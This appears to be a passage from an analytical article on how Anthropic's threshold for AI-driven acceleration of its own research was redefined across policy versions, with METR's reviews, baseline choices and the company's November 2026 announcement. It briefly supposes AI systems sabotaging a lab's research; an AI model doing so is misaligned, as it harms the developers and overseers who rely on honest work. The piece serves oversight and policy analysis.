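Readers also pointed out that the doubling could refer to either progress or researchers' productivity. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling progress takes a productivity gain of about 5.3x, so the 4x gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would have met the threshold if it refers to productivity, but not if it refers to progress.

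In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled the question in favour of overall capability. On its website, Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, though the changelog refers to "some substantive changes".

Anthropic replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It also required that AI could plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, compute or general productivity. Finally, it added that models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

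### The fastest three generations

In July, Anthropic added another historical baseline. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest progress that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

| Version | Baseline | What has to double | Role of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Average for early 2018 to early 2024 | Growth in effective compute of the world's best model | Absent from the detailed test |
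| 3.0, February 2026 | 2018–2024 progress | "AI progress" | A model could produce the speed-up |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Expected rate without significant AI help | Progress in overall capability | Plausibly a substantial cause |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Expected rate or fastest extended rate, whichever is higher | Progress in overall capability | Plausibly a substantial cause, with further acceleration likely |

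A hypothetical lab illustrates how the changes move the trigger. It gained an average of 8 points a year on a capability scale from 2018 to 2024, and its fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 14 points a year. It now gains 24. The next table gives the pace at which the lab would cross each threshold, leaving aside what caused the speedup.

| Version | If its no-AI baseline is now 10 points a year | If its no-AI baseline is now 16 points a year |
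| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 and 3.0 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.1 | 20 | 32 |
| 3.4 | 28 | 32 |

At 24 points a year, the lab has crossed the earliest threshold in both cases. It has crossed the April threshold only if its progress without AI would have slowed to 10 points, and it has not crossed the July threshold in either case. The July threshold is never easier to cross than the April one, because it keeps April's comparison and adds another.

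Anthropic made the change because of a case that came up in discussion. Suppose the same lab still gains 14 points a year, but without AI it would have slowed to 7. AI has doubled its pace, so it would have crossed the April threshold even though its trend is straight. Anthropic does not want this to count, because the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting the help from AI, leaving the rate of progress unchanged. The threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. Anthropic admits that this has been difficult to define in a workable way.

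That reason is sensible if the only danger is runaway acceleration. But the slowdown could end, for example if a large order of chips arrives, and the lab's pace would then jump. A lab that gets half its progress from AI also depends heavily on systems that could sabotage its research. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate threshold, which does not depend on the rate of progress.

A smaller edit also makes the July threshold harder to cross. The April version required only that a continuing trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while the July version requires that this seem likely. A lab that AI had made permanently twice as fast, with no sign of a further increase, might not meet the July threshold.

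Whether Anthropic can identify three suitable generations depends on how it counts them, which the policy doesn't specify. If only whole version numbers count, the three could be Claude 1, 2 and 3, which came out before AI was writing much of the company's code. Claude 4 followed in May 2025. But a baseline from those years would be uncertain, because the early models have few benchmark scores, and low, because the best public scores hardly rose in the year after GPT-4.

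If decimal versions count as generations, Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7 make three in about a year, from early 2024 to February 2025. AI's contribution was probably still small then, but a year is a short time for "extended" progress. METR's baseline period for Anthropic, March 2024 to October 2025, is longer and perhaps the closest match to the policy's wording. AI may have added roughly 10% to the company's average pace in that period, and the policy doesn't specify how much help is significant.

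### What "the rate we'd expect" leaves open

The expected rate could be the no-AI baseline or an extrapolation of the earlier trend, which someone could have written down before the current period began.

The wording of the policy supports both a no-AI baseline and an extrapolated trend. The policy has a separate condition that AI plausibly caused much of the doubling. This condition would be unnecessary if Anthropic divided by a true no-AI baseline, because the result would already measure only AI's contribution. It makes more sense with an extrapolated trend, because unexpected growth in staff or compute could also produce a doubling. But in the July changelog, Anthropic describes the straight-trend case as progress much faster than it would be without advanced AI tools, which is a comparison with a no-AI baseline.

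By METR's central estimates, the acceleration is a factor of about 2 relative to the old pace but about 1.7 relative to a no-AI baseline, so the choice of baseline determines whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

Even someone who chose the no-AI baseline would have to decide whether it means the company losing AI tomorrow or never having adopted it, because the policy doesn't specify.

It also no longer specifies whose progress counts. The 2025 version referred to the world's most capable model, while later versions refer only to overall AI capabilities. METR's slope ratio is 1.9 for Anthropic but 1.4 for all developers together, so a threshold based on the whole field would be much further away. Anthropic's published reasoning concerns its own models and rate of progress, which suggests that the threshold refers to the company's own progress.

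### Reference years at other organisations

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, used 2024 as the baseline for self-improvement. A model could reach the highest level by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, if the faster pace lasted for several months. A lower level measured labour rather than progress, comparing the model's help with giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, again relative to 2024.

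OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is far more than Anthropic's doubling, and its reference year widens the gap. By Epoch AI's slopes, five times the pace after the April 2024 bend is about nine times the pace before it. OpenAI's level would therefore be reached at a much later stage of automation.

Google DeepMind treats automation and acceleration as separate levels. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch gives roughly a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching either one by late 2027.

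METR's 2025 forecasting question asked about six years of progress happening in two, a threefold speed-up. It used nearly the same baseline period as Anthropic's first threshold. If normal growth is 35-fold a year, as Anthropic estimates, METR's event would require growth of about 43,000-fold a year for two years, while Anthropic's threshold would require 1,225-fold growth in a single year. Like Anthropic's first definition, the question did not require AI to be the cause, so forecasts of that event are not forecasts of how much AI will contribute to research.

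### The dispute over the July models

METR had already criticized the way Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its first under the new policy, ruled out danger from automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR recommended better surveys and asked for leading indicators, which would show a change earlier than finished models do.

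The next report appeared in mid-August and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the new threshold took effect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. The company had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But the public version of the report put AI's speed-up of research below a factor of 2, and the private version did not rule out a higher figure.

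In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR's disagreement with Anthropic was therefore about whether the company had crossed that threshold.

METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private report. That is below 2, but by less than the rounding in Anthropic's original threshold. A growth rate 1.97 times the old pace of 35-fold a year is about 1,100-fold a year, which is between the rounded threshold of 1,000 and the exact value for a doubled rate, 1,225 (35 squared). However, the indicator had a different baseline, so it would not necessarily have crossed the 2025 threshold.

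When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the result depends on the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that it has been met. Admitting that a model had plausibly crossed the threshold would probably have been enough under the 2025 policy, but it isn't under the current one. The older rule seems better for something that METR calls an early warning, because waiting until a doubling is certain defeats the purpose.

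Anthropic's public position then changed within days. The company was preparing to go public, which required it to disclose risks to investors in a filing called an S-1. On 2 November it amended the filing to state that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still assessing the data. Anthropic was also considering policy changes to preserve human control over the development of future models.

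Cotra wrote on 6 November that, based on METR's assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra summarised the threshold as a doubling of the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's overall estimate of about 2 fits the doubling, and its view that AI caused most of the acceleration easily meets the requirement that AI be a plausible cause. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

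Cotra's reading is reasonable if the expected rate is an extrapolation of the old rate. If it is a true no-AI baseline, METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is below 2, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be higher than 2.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing again and announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it made the decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing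 is about where the company's research is heading.

The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, since the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. This also has a practical advantage, because benchmark scores lag behind the research.

But outsiders can at least roughly check an observed slope ratio, which they can't do with a confidential forecast. The forecast also still needs a baseline, because Anthropic has to compare the progress it expects with the progress it would expect without AI. It has published neither number. The announcement also doesn't answer METR's point about July, because a company can expect to double its pace without having done so yet.

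The date of the crossing matters because Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any risk report that covers models past the threshold, if redactions would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research even though the rule didn't require it. If Anthropic had decided in August that it had crossed the threshold, and the report was redacted to that degree, outside reviewers would have had to cover every section.

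### A fixed baseline or an updated one

The main advantage of a fixed historical baseline is that a company has to choose it before it knows the result. A fixed baseline also prevents AI's growing role in research from gradually raising the standard for normal progress, as it would if the company compared each year with the last. Outsiders can also calculate the trigger themselves if the company publishes its measure of progress.

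A fixed baseline also makes it more obvious when a company changes its rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz expects labs to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but wants them to honour it even then. Anthropic used four wordings in sixteen months. It gave a reason for each change, and the changes do not prove that it was trying to avoid a crossing. But the July change made the threshold harder to cross only months before the company announced that the threshold had been met, and outsiders could not calculate how much difference the change made.

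There is also a case for measuring the pace of progress regardless of its cause. Regulators and safety researchers have less time to respond when models improve twice as fast, whether the speedup comes from AI, chips or a new training method.

AI can hardly have caused the 2024 bend, yet the bend would have nearly set off a false alarm about automation under a baseline that ended in early 2024. Such a baseline could also miss a real change in later years if slower growth in compute and staff offset AI's help.

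An updated baseline can allow for both problems, and it measures how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which is what matters for a feedback loop. But it depends on unpublished data about compute, staff and training, and on judgements about a hypothetical lab. The company making those judgements has a commercial interest in the answer and, as METR found, even a reviewer with extensive access may be unable to publish the evidence.

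Anthropic's July wording requires a doubling against both kinds of baseline, so underestimating AI's help or overestimating the earlier pace can by itself prevent a crossing. A company that wanted an early warning could instead act when either ratio reached 2. It would have more false alarms, but these would be much less disruptive if they led to better logs and an outside review than if each one stopped development. In its policy, Anthropic similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding precautions.
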